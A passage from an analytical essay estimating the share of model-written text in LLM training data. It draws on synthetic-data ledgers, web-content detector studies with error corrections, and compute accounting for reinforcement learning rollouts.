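| 2026 | *K2-Horizon* | 21.9 trillion | About 10 trillion synthetic | 45% as stated; 65–68% with synthetic text from public datasets |

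DatologyAI, which prepared the data for Trinity Large, generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. The developers drew their 17 trillion training tokens from the 20-trillion-token mixture in proportion to its three phases. If the mixture contained all 8 trillion synthetic tokens once, the model was trained on about 6.8 trillion of them. This estimate is uncertain because the share would be lower if DatologyAI left some out, as NVIDIA did with its Indian-language data, and could be higher if some were repeated.

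The advertised synthetic totals for Trinity Large and K2-Horizon are similar, at 8 trillion and 10 trillion tokens. But the synthetic web text for Trinity Large came from rephrasing selected documents, for example by turning a page into questions and answers or making its style more suitable for teaching. DatologyAI used similar methods for the other languages and for code. Most of this text would count as human under the lenient rule. A large part of K2-Horizon's synthetic text consists of solutions that a model worked out itself, which would not count as human even under that rule. The total number of synthetic tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a model still depends on human content.

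Almost all of the uncertainty about Motif 3's synthetic share comes from text from reused datasets. The developers name the NVIDIA datasets they used and say that these make up about 70% of the corpus. They also mention synthetic questions and answers of their own, but give no synthetic total. In the K2 Team's selection from NVIDIA's pretraining datasets, about 73% of the tokens were model-written. If the same share applied to Motif's NVIDIA data, about 51% of the corpus would be model-written, before counting Motif's own synthetic text. This estimate is rough because Motif started from all the released parts, including web data that the K2 Team had rejected, and then applied its own filters.

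The "English Web" category supplied nearly half of A.X K2's pretraining tokens, assuming no data was repeated. Its largest source was Nemotron-CC 2.1, which was at least 85% synthetic after the K2 Team's filtering. SK Telecom filtered the web text by educational value and later also by difficulty, so it may have kept a different part of the dataset. A reader could still mistake this category for three or four trillion tokens of human writing, when models might have rephrased most of it.

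*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also groups filtered and synthetic crawl text together when describing NVIDIA's own training mixture. The first phase lasted about 15 trillion tokens and the second about 5 trillion, so the two kinds of crawl text together made up 46% of the run, which is the upper limit for the synthetic part. The three-quarters figure from the K2 ledger shouldn't be used to split this total, because NVIDIA also used medium-quality pages that the K2 Team had discarded. Outside the crawl data, the mixture includes synthetic examples in the style of fine-tuning data for code, science and general questions.

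The subject breakdown for Mellum 2 reveals little about how much of its training data was written by humans. Kojic and colleagues give the proportions of web text, code and mathematics in each of three training phases. From these, code accounts for about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 34% of the run. Three passes through raw source code supplied only 27% of those code tokens. The rest came from web pages containing code and from synthetic or partly synthetic datasets, such as generated code reviews, tests and translations between programming languages. It isn't possible to say how much came from each. Since the proportion of code rose from 23% in the first phase to 59% in the last, the human share probably changed during training.

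### How much of a trend there is

The amount of synthetic text in open pretraining recipes has grown. The dataset for phi-1.5 contained about 30 billion tokens in 2023. Three years later, the K2 Team used more than 300 times as much synthetic text, and DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for a single family of models. Synthetic text was once used for small experimental models and is now an ordinary part of large training runs.

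The evidence for a rising *share* is weaker. Phi-1.5 was already trained mostly on synthetic text, while Olmo 3, two years later, was trained largely on crawled pages. For the large 2026 runs where the synthetic share can be estimated, it ranges from about 40% to 68%, but the estimates depend on different assumptions. The share in the first Nemotron-CC was lower, at 30%, but that was a dataset developers could mix with other data, not a complete training recipe. Synthetic text appears to have grown from a minor ingredient to about half of the pretraining tokens in several large open models, with exceptions in both directions.

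The recent models are also not independent examples, because K2-Horizon, Motif 3, A.X K2 and NVIDIA's own Nemotron models all draw on the same family of datasets. If NVIDIA had released only filtered pages, the three other developers might have trained on trillions fewer synthetic tokens, even with the same views about synthetic data. Quirks of the models that rephrased the pages can also spread through the shared data to several model families that appear separate.

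Published recipes do not give the share for a closed frontier model. Open developers have good reasons to use public synthetic datasets, which are free, already filtered and large. OpenAI and other closed laboratories can also use text from partner organisations, users' conversations and work by paid professionals, which could raise the human share. But they also have stronger models to generate text and far more money to run them, which could lower it. Either effect could be larger, so the open recipes show only which mixtures are workable at this scale.

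## Estimating how much web text is already model-written

The ledgers above count a web page as human-written unless the makers of the dataset report that a model rewrote it. That is a safe assumption for pages collected before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then people have put a great deal of chatbot text online, most of it unlabelled. Web crawlers collect this text too, so it ends up in the "natural" or "web" part of a training corpus.

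Some early guesses were far too high. In 2022 the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Estimates from recent surveys still range from 10% to 74%, mostly because the surveys count different things.

### How detectors work and fail

Nobody can look up whether a person or a model wrote a typical web page, so almost all estimates rely on detectors, programs that guess from the text. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) divides detectors into two kinds. Some look for a watermark, a hidden signal that the company running the model added to the text. Others look for traces that the model left by accident. Watermarks require the company's cooperation, so surveys of the web use the second kind.

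A trained detector is usually a small language model trained on many examples labelled "human" or "AI" to tell them apart. Open Pangram, the detector behind several of the estimates below, works this way. Binoculars is a "zero-shot" detector, which needs no labelled examples. It uses two language models. It measures how surprising the text's words are to one model, then divides this by how surprising the other model's predictions are at the same points. The division allows for unusual subjects, which make any text more surprising. If the ratio is low, the words are about as predictable as a model's own choices, and Binoculars flags the text as AI-written.

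Detectors often do better in tests than on real pages. Dingfelder and Riess found that 94.7% of the texts by one Claude model in DetectRL, a popular test collection, opened with "Here is" or a similar phrase. A detector trained on these texts learned to detect the phrase. Most people who publish a chatbot's answer presumably delete that line first. Paraphrasing the rest makes detection harder still.

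Detector accuracy also varies with the kind of page. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human-written test texts. It flagged 4.5% of English pages collected before 2022, when almost nothing online came from a chatbot, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests page templates set off the detector. It caught 72% of the model-written texts in a large English benchmark but only 36% of those in other languages.

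Partly model-written text is a separate problem because detectors can disagree widely about it. In a collection of essays and scientific texts that people wrote together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. The texts are mixed and the two programs measure different things, so neither number is simply wrong.

### Correcting for known errors

If a detector's error rates are known, the share of pages it flags can be converted into an estimate of the true share. Let π be the true model-written share. The detector flags the model-written pages at its true-positive rate and the human-written pages at its false-positive rate, so

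flagged share = π · true-positive rate + (1 − π) · false-positive rate

Solving for π gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts the share of pages a detector flags to account for its error rates. Suppose a detector flags 8% of a collection, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 95%. The true share is (8 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 3.3%. In a collection of 1,000 pages, about 33 would be model-written. The detector would flag 32 of them along with 48 human-written pages, so most of the flagged pages would be false alarms even though the detector is right 95% of the time.

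When few pages are model-written, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The same 8% flagged would mean a true share of 4.4% if that rate were 4%, but only 2.2% if it were 6%. The false-positive rate matters less as the share of model-written pages grows. If the detector flagged 40% of pages, the corrected estimate would be about 39%, and changing the false-positive rate by a point would hardly affect it. At higher shares, the true-positive rate matters more.

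### Model-written pages in Common Crawl

Visokay and colleagues provide the most careful estimate so far. They analysed 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains, using all 71 snapshots that the web archive Common Crawl published from January 2019 to August 2026. Eligible pages were those that the crawler had captured successfully and that had at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which excluded login screens, menus and other pages with little to read. About 58% of captures qualified.

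For each snapshot, the researchers sorted domains into six groups by PageRank, a score that is high when other high-scoring domains link to a site. They took every domain in the highest-scoring group and a sample from each of the others, then picked pages at random within each domain. This gave them enough pages from the small, high-scoring groups, since a simple random sample would have included very few of them. They later reweighted the results to match all eligible pages.

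Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars also scored the pages containing English. The researchers then estimated the true share with a more elaborate version of the correction above, which let error rates vary by language, site type, page length and PageRank group. They took true-positive rates from collections of texts with known authors, and false-positive rates from snapshots made before 2022. When they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of those early pages, it flagged only two, so Open Pangram's many flags there were almost certainly mistakes.

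They estimate that, on average, 23.6% of eligible pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, though the share varied widely. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These rates imply shares of about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with model-written or model-edited text |
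|---|---|
| All eligible pages | 23.6% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| 150–299 words | 16.7% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The most central domains include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The two least central groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, held about 70% of eligible pages and accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021. Differences in page type explain little of the pattern. When the researchers gave .com and .gov pages the same mix of languages, lengths and PageRank groups, the gap between them narrowed only from 23.6 to 18.9 points.

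The narrow statistical margin on the main estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty. There is no large set of recent web pages with known authors, so if a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2024, it is unclear whether models are writing more of the web or human writing has changed in ways that cause more false positives. The main estimate assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Most variants of this assumption gave 22% to 24%, and assuming no change gave 27.7%. But in a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift over time, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%. The estimate for pages without English is especially uncertain, because only one detector scored them and it misses most model-written text in other languages.

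### Why other estimates differ

#### New pages or all pages

Most of the web is old, so the estimated share of AI-written text is lower for all pages than for recent ones. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Open Pangram to check 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship in 10%. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. According to Pew's notes on method, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the 35% figure may not hold for undated pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also found a share of about 35% among newly published websites they sampled from the Internet Archive in mid-2025.

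The marketing company Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers a narrower set of 55,400 dated English articles and lists from Common Crawl. By the average of three detectors, about half of those published in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated, a share that had been stable since early 2025. Graphite reports error rates below 2%, but it measured how often the detectors missed AI text using articles it had generated from a standard prompt, and it didn't test articles that a person had reworked.

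The model-written share can hold steady among new articles and still rise across the web, because new pages keep diluting the old ones. But a steady share doesn't explain why the rise sped up. If half of all new pages were model-written every year and turnover stayed constant, the overall share would approach 50% more and more slowly. Either the model-written share of other pages, such as shop listings and company websites, is now catching up with that of articles, or one of the two trends is partly a product of the detectors.

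#### Written or edited

*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports the highest figure. The search-marketing company Ahrefs used its own detector and found AI-generated content in 74.2% of 900,000 new pages from April 2025. Gandon (2026), in a message to a mailing list on web standards, quotes the breakdown: 2.5% of the pages were purely AI, 71.7% were mixed and 25.8% were purely human. The AI share is therefore either 2.5% or about 74%, depending on whether mixed pages count. Graphite's detectors labelled very few articles as mixed (Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%), so the companies also seem to disagree about what counts as AI-edited text.

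Neither extreme is right for a training ledger, because the strict rule requires counting the human-written words on each mixed page, and detectors don't count them reliably.

#### Which pages a study leaves out

Pew's estimate of 10% is hard to reconcile with Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8% for English-only pages, since both used the same detector on Common Crawl data from the summer of 2026. Pew did not limit its sample to pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that, without this limit and without extracting the main text, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range includes Pew's figure, but 10% is below it.

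Correcting Pew's result for detector errors doesn't close the gap either. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If the true share were 33%, it would have to miss more than 70% of model-written pages to flag only 10% of all pages. Pew's set-up was evidently more cautious, since it flagged far fewer early pages than the 4.5% above, and it probably missed more model-written pages too. It's unclear how much of the gap this explains.

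#### Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers

Well-edited sources have lower shares. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of older articles, which then flagged over 5% of new English ones. The researchers treat this figure, now two years old, as a lower bound. In a study that Visokay and colleagues cite, about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 showed AI use, mostly in small local papers.

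Weixin Liang and colleagues, whose method Visokay and colleagues describe, inferred the share of model-modified text in scientific papers from changes in word frequencies across whole collections, without judging individual papers. The idea resembles the correction formula. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of model-written ones. If it appears in 3% of this year's abstracts, about (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%, are model-written. In practice the method uses many words, because people may pick up any one of them from chatbots and use it in their own writing.

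| Study | What it counted | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All Common Crawl pages with enough text, August 2026 | Written or edited by a model, corrected for errors | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
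| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mainly AI-generated | About 50% |
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Any AI-generated content | 74.2% |
| Brooks and colleagues | New English Wikipedia articles, 2024 | Flagged at a 1% false-positive rate | Over 5% |

#### Pages or tokens

The table gives shares of pages or websites, but measuring the makeup of training data requires shares of tokens. Longer pages are more often model-written, so pages with model-written text should make up a larger share of tokens than of pages. If the three length groups in the Common Crawl study had hypothetical averages of 1,000, 220 and 100 words, these pages would hold about 28% of all words, compared with 23.6% of pages. People still wrote some of those words. In the median text of the co-written test collection, models produced 77% of the tokens. If that proportion applied to every flagged page, models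 would have written about 22% of all words, so the page share may be an acceptable approximation of the token share.

### The hidden share in a ledger

Suppose that a developer declares 10 trillion synthetic tokens and 12 trillion natural ones, roughly the split that K2-Horizon's headline figures suggest. Model-written text makes up 45% of the total. It becomes the majority once it passes 11 trillion tokens, so one hidden trillion among the 12 trillion natural tokens is enough. That is a hidden share of 8.3%. For any ledger with S synthetic and N natural tokens, where N is larger, the threshold is

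(N − S) / 2N

A developer could test the natural part with a detector. If the detector had the error rates in the example above and flagged 8%, the corrected share would be 3.3%. That would add 0.4 trillion tokens to the model-written total and bring it to 47% of the corpus. Using the uncorrected 8% would put the total at almost exactly half. For half the corpus to be model-written, the corrected share would have to be 8.3%, which means the detector would have to flag 12.5%.

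Raw web text passed that level during 2024, if the Common Crawl estimates are right. At the August 2026 share, 12 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text would include 2.8 trillion written by models, which would bring the model-written share of the whole corpus to 58%. No developer trains on unfiltered web text, though. The web estimates also don't apply to the code, books and academic papers in the natural part of a corpus. If only 8 of the 12 trillion tokens came from the web, the hidden share of the web text would have to reach 12.5%.

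Model-written text makes up an estimated 68% of K2-Horizon's training data, even without counting model-written web text. If 8.3% of the remaining 7 trillion tokens were also model-written, the share would be 71%.

### What lowers the hidden share

Using older crawls is the most reliable way to lower the hidden share. A snapshot from 2021 contains practically no chatbot text. If a developer took 70% of its web text from crawls before 2023, 15% from January 2025 and 15% from August 2026, the hidden share would be about 5%, below the threshold. But old crawls don't cover recent events, and each new crawl has a higher share of model-written text.

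Deduplication, the removal of repeated pages, can raise or lower the model-written share of web text. It should catch sites that publish thousands of nearly identical pages, but a model can easily word each page differently, and a program that compares wording may then keep them all. Removing repeats across snapshots probably raises the share, because older pages have had time to appear in more snapshots. A human-written page from 2015 may appear in dozens and a chatbot's page from last month in only one, but after deduplication each counts once.

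Quality filters could have the largest effect, because they often discard most of a crawl. Suppose that 10% of pages are model-written and that a filter keeps 10% of the human-written pages. The model-written share falls to about 5% if the filter keeps 5% of the model-written pages, and rises to about 18% if it keeps 20% of them.

Filtering could lower or raise the share of model-written text. A filter that selects universities, government sites and other central domains should lower it, since these domains have the lowest shares. Brooks and colleagues found that the Wikipedia articles flagged by their detectors were typically of lower quality and often self-promotional, and a good filter ought to reject such pages. But filters that select longer pages favour the length group with the highest share. Many filters also use a language model's ratings of educational value, which may favour the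 tidy, explanatory prose that chatbots readily produce. Neither Visokay and colleagues nor Pew measured the share that remains after such filtering, so it could be well above or below that of the raw web.

Developers can also use a detector to filter out model-written text, though it would miss a good deal. Removing every page flagged by a detector with a true-positive rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% would reduce the model-written share of English web text from 32.8% to 12.5%, and would also remove one in 22 human-written pages.

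A developer would do better to use the detector to compare the corpus before and after quality filtering. Filtered pages may differ from the rest, so the developer would need to measure the false-positive rate on pages from before 2022 that passed the same filter. Among early English pages, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.9% of the longest group and 2.2% of the medium-length group. When the true share is a few percent, a difference of that size could change the estimated hidden share in the natural part of the corpus from 8% to almost zero.

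## Counting compute instead of tokens

A count of training tokens can miss most of the text used in a model's reinforcement learning, because the dataset for this stage usually contains only tasks and the model writes the rest during training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. In their standard set-up, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per step, with up to 14,336 tokens per attempt. At that rate, the 7,400 steps of their longest run with this model would produce 5.7 million attempts, over 100 per problem, and as many as 81 billion tokens. If the problems averaged 200 tokens each, the dataset would contain only about 11 million.

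An analyst could add the rollout tokens to the token count if the developer reported them. But a rollout token takes more work than a token of web text, because the model has to generate it before training on it, and developers discard some rollouts. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, includes this extra work.

### Operations per token

Let N be the number of active parameters, meaning those a model uses for each token. A dense model uses nearly all of its parameters for each token, while a sparse model uses only some of them. K2-Horizon's flagship, for example, has about 376 billion parameters but uses 23.6 billion for any one token.

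Running a token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2N operations. During training, the program must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4N more. These approximations give the usual prices:

- training on a token that already exists: 6N
- generating a token: 2N
- generating a token and then training on it: 8N
- generating a token in a rollout that the developer discards: 2N

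*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) keeps generation and training apart for this reason:

reinforcement learning compute = 2N · (tokens generated) + 6N · (tokens used in updates)

If a developer generates four attempts of equal length and trains on one, each token used in training takes 4 · 2N + 6N, or 14N, FLOPs. That is more than twice the compute for a pretraining token.

The figure of 8N is at the low end of what researchers use. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) uses 10N, because its training program runs each finished rollout through the model once more to recompute its token probabilities. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also use 10N, but their extra 2N comes from running a frozen copy of the model that keeps the new version from drifting too far. With both passes the total is 12N, as *Evaluation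 and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gets 8N by including the frozen copy and leaving out generation, so two papers can give the same figure for different work.

Distillation can take even more compute. In the on-policy version, the student model writes the rollouts and a teacher model computes its own probabilities for every token. This adds twice the teacher's parameter count to the compute per token, so a teacher five times as large as the student raises the total from 10N to 20N, where N is the student's parameter count.

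The number of rollouts is also a poor guide to compute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares ordinary reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the parameters instead of calculating an adjustment for each one. Evolution strategies needed 4.7 times as many rollouts but fewer operations in total, partly because each token took 2N operations instead of 10N.

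At 8N, a rollout token takes a third more compute than a pretraining token, and at 12N it takes twice as much. Counting compute instead of tokens therefore makes only a modest difference once rollouts are included. Leaving rollouts out causes a much larger error.

### A ledger in operations

K2-Horizon's flagship trained on 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens. At 6N operations per token, this took about 2.1 × 10²⁴. By the token ledger's estimate under the strict rule, models wrote about 10 trillion of these tokens and people wrote the other 5.1 trillion.

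| Item | Tokens | Operations per token | Total operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human-written text | 5.1 trillion | 6 × 23.6 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Estimate |
| Pretraining on model-written text | 10 trillion | 6 × 23.6 billion | 1.42 × 10²⁴ | Estimate |
| Generating synthetic text | 10 trillion | 2 × 32 billion | 6.4 × 10²³ | Generator size is an assumption |
| Reinforcement learning rollouts | 1 trillion | 8 × 23.6 billion | 1.9 × 10²³ | Number of tokens is an assumption |
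| Total | | | 2.97 × 10²⁴ | |

The generator's 32 billion active parameters and the trillion rollout tokens are illustrative figures, not K2 data. The ledger leaves out mid-training and fine-tuning. It also counts rollouts as entirely model-written, although a search agent's rollout can include web pages that people wrote.

| What the ledger includes | Human share of compute, strict rule |
|---|---|
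| Pretraining | 34% |
| Pretraining and rollouts | 31% |
| Pretraining and generation of synthetic text | 26% |
| All three | 24% |

Under the lenient rule, about half of the pretraining compute counts as human, and the share falls to 36% when the ledger includes everything.

#### Whether generation belongs in the ledger

Generating synthetic text is part of the compute used to make a model, and a developer with a fixed compute budget has to weigh it against longer training. But the new model learns only when it trains on the text, and the total already includes 6N FLOPs per token for that training.

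Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether the compute used to train a larger model should count too if that model generated the data. K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model shows how much this could matter. It is dense and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as the flagship's. Including the training of a generator like this one would more than double the total compute. People wrote about a third of its pretraining text, so the human share would rise again, from 24% to about 30%. Counting the compute for generating data but not for training the generator therefore makes the new model look less dependent on human text than it is.

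For estimating what a model learned from, an analyst should leave generation out of the human share and report it on a separate line.

#### How the assumptions affect the result

A generator with 32 billion active parameters is probably on the large side. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used a generator with about 3 billion active parameters for one set of factual questions and one with 22 billion for much of its legal data. Generating 10 trillion tokens would take 0.6 × 10²³ operations with the smaller generator and 4.4 × 10²³ with the larger.

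On the other hand, a generator also has to process its prompt, which takes about 2N FLOPs per token. Rephrasing a page therefore takes about twice as much compute as the length of the output suggests, and for the K2 texts based on eight retrieved documents, processing the prompt may have taken more compute than generating the output. Unused text, such as most of NVIDIA's Indian-language data, also adds to the total.

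Developers can spread this compute over several models. If the K2 Team divided it equally among its five larger models, the flagship's share would fall from 6.4 × 10²³ operations to 1.3 × 10²³.

The share of compute used for generation also depends on the size of the new model. If the generator has G active parameters and the new model has N, generating a token takes G/(3N) times as much compute as training on it once. With the 32-billion-parameter generator, this ratio is 0.45 for the K2 flagship but about 12 for the smallest K2 model, which has 0.88 billion active parameters. Generation may therefore account for most of the compute behind a small model that learns from a large one. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion pretraining tokens, the same 10 trillion synthetic tokens would add less than a tenth to the 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations of pretraining.

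The trillion rollout tokens may be an overestimate for K2-Horizon. Supervised fine-tuning of the flagship used 330 billion tokens, or 4.7 × 10²² operations, and took 8.6 days. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, enough for about 135 billion rollout tokens with the same number of chips and the same efficiency. The team trained five specialised versions of the model, partly in parallel, so the real number could be several times higher, but reaching a trillion would take seven times as many tokens.

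### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

Companies usually report chip-hours or money rather than operations, and reinforcement learning looks much larger in these units. Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning by the 8N rule, but rollouts took about 95% of the running time in *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained agents on tasks in a simulated household.

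*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) explains the discrepancy. In training, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once, so its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) allow for this by assuming that reinforcement learning has lower utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. They assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning they assume 5% to 20%, although their appendix gives 1% to 10%. At the geometric mean of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning takes 2.3 times as much chip time as one in pretraining, or 7.2 times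 with the appendix's figures.

One trillion rollout tokens make up 8% of the operations in pretraining and reinforcement learning combined, but they would make up 17% of the chip time under the first assumption and 39% under the second.

### Reported shares of reinforcement learning

Until about 2024, reinforcement learning could hardly affect the total because, according to Epoch AI, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all of post-training. Reasoning models changed this, because developers found that increasing post-training compute improved results as much as a similar proportional increase in pretraining, while adding only a small fraction as much compute.

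*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives unusually exact figures. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Training R1 itself took roughly another 41,000 chip-hours, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000, a figure rarely published for this kind of work. Together, these come to about 5.5% of pretraining compute, not counting earlier experiments with a smaller model.

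Later in 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 chips "at pretraining scale". The phrase could refer to the number of chips, the number of operations or only the order of magnitude. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that, according to xAI, Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for this stage as Grok 3. Without Grok 3's figure, nobody can convert that increase into a share of training compute. The same is true of OpenAI's increase of more than tenfold from o1 to o3, which Khatri and colleagues mention. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), reinforcement learning is still a small fraction of the training cost of both models.

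The highest figure comes from the coding company Cursor, which claims in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did, after a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning. If nearly all of the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning and the total only just exceeded pretraining, the previous version's post-training would have used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, close to DeepSeek's figure. Cursor gives no absolute numbers, so outsiders can't check the claim, and a specialised coding model may not be typical. Still, it suggests that post-training can use a much larger share of compute than it did in earlier models.

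The K2 Team, by contrast, says pretraining used most of its compute. Reinforcement learning took 35% of the flagship's post-training days, but days are a poor measure of compute when several versions train in parallel.

| Case | Reported or estimated figure | What it is compared with | Post-training share of the final run (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most models before reasoning models, by Epoch AI | Post-training: about 1% | Pretraining compute | About 1% |
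| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | Reinforcement learning: 3.75% | Pretraining compute, apparently in chip-hours | 3.6% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Reinforcement learning: 10 times as much | Same stage for Grok 3 | No basis for an estimate |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | Post-training: over 100% | Pretraining compute of the base model | Over 50% |
| K2-Horizon flagship, 2026 | Reinforcement learning: 35% | Days of post-training | No basis for an estimate |
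| OpenAI, 2024 | Final runs: 9.6% | Spending on all research and development compute | Not applicable |
| Z.ai, 2024–2025 | Final runs: 12.3% | Same | Not applicable |
| MiniMax, 2024–2025 | Final runs: 22.6% | Same | Not applicable |

Denain and Wu estimated the last three figures, two of them from the stock-market filings of the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest of the spending went to experiments, unreleased models and the generation of synthetic data, among other things. A developer could therefore spend more on generating data than on the final run, and an account of the final run would not show it. The filings do not list spending on data generation separately, so it could also be small.

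#### Will the share keep rising?

Epoch AI mentions an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months if pretraining compute stayed constant. Another tenfold increase would then require a much larger total budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that such growth could not continue for much more than a year.

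Shen and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget among training stages, using chess because experiments with large language models would cost too much. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on model-generated lines of play and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. A poorly pretrained model gained little from reinforcement learning, but further pretraining helped less and less once the model was good enough.

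This gives developers a reason to shift compute towards reinforcement learning as budgets grow, though the percentages may not apply to language models. If the K2 flagship had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the human share of compute across the two stages would have been 17% instead of 34%. By the 8N rule, that would have required about 11 trillion rollout tokens.

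### Whether compute measures learning

Compute is a measure of expense, and a developer can spend a great deal without teaching the model anything. The common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a group with identical scores. *Selective Rollout* points out that such a group still costs as much as any other unless the program filters it out before the update. When each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of identical scores is

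pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that all eight attempts get the same result is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, but 43% for a task it solves nine times out of ten. A run with too many easy or nearly impossible tasks could therefore use a lot of compute for little learning.

Even a useful rollout may teach a model less per operation than human text does. A pass-or-fail score, like a rater's choice between two answers, contains at most one bit of information, while pretraining gives the model a target to predict at every token. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning is very inefficient, typically requiring 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much when it answers.

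Epoch AI replied in 2026 that Ord had to read the slopes from a few points on charts with unnumbered horizontal axes, and that better methods can make the slope much steeper. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues support the second point. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated limit of its success rate from 52% to 61%. Equal amounts of compute can evidently produce quite different amounts of learning, so 30% of the compute need not account for 30% of what the model learned. The same is true of pretraining, where the last trillion tokens take as much compute as the first but the model usually learns less from them.

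A related objection is that reinforcement learning hardly changes the model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it in its subtitle as "Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning", which would mean it mainly selects among abilities the model already had. *Neural Thickets* argues that models specialized for many tasks have parameters close to those of the pretrained model, so training may not have to change the parameters much to reach one. On this view, a stage that uses a lot of compute could leave in place nearly everything the model learned from human text.

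But a small change in the parameters can have a large effect on behaviour. If a specialist really does lie close to the pretrained model, then distance is a bad measure of how much the training mattered. *Selective Rollout* trained its agents by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, so this training would count as zero if measured by how far the original parameters moved. To find out how much the rollouts mattered, an analyst has to measure their influence on the model's behaviour.

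Shen and colleagues looked at behaviour directly and found support for both sides. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves that it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also strengthened some wrong ones. The larger models became better at solving a puzzle on the first try, but their chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries barely improved, as one would expect if training mainly selected among existing abilities. These models had at most 1 billion parameters and reasoned in chess moves, so the balance between selecting old abilities and developing new ones could differ in a frontier model with a much longer reinforcement learning stage.

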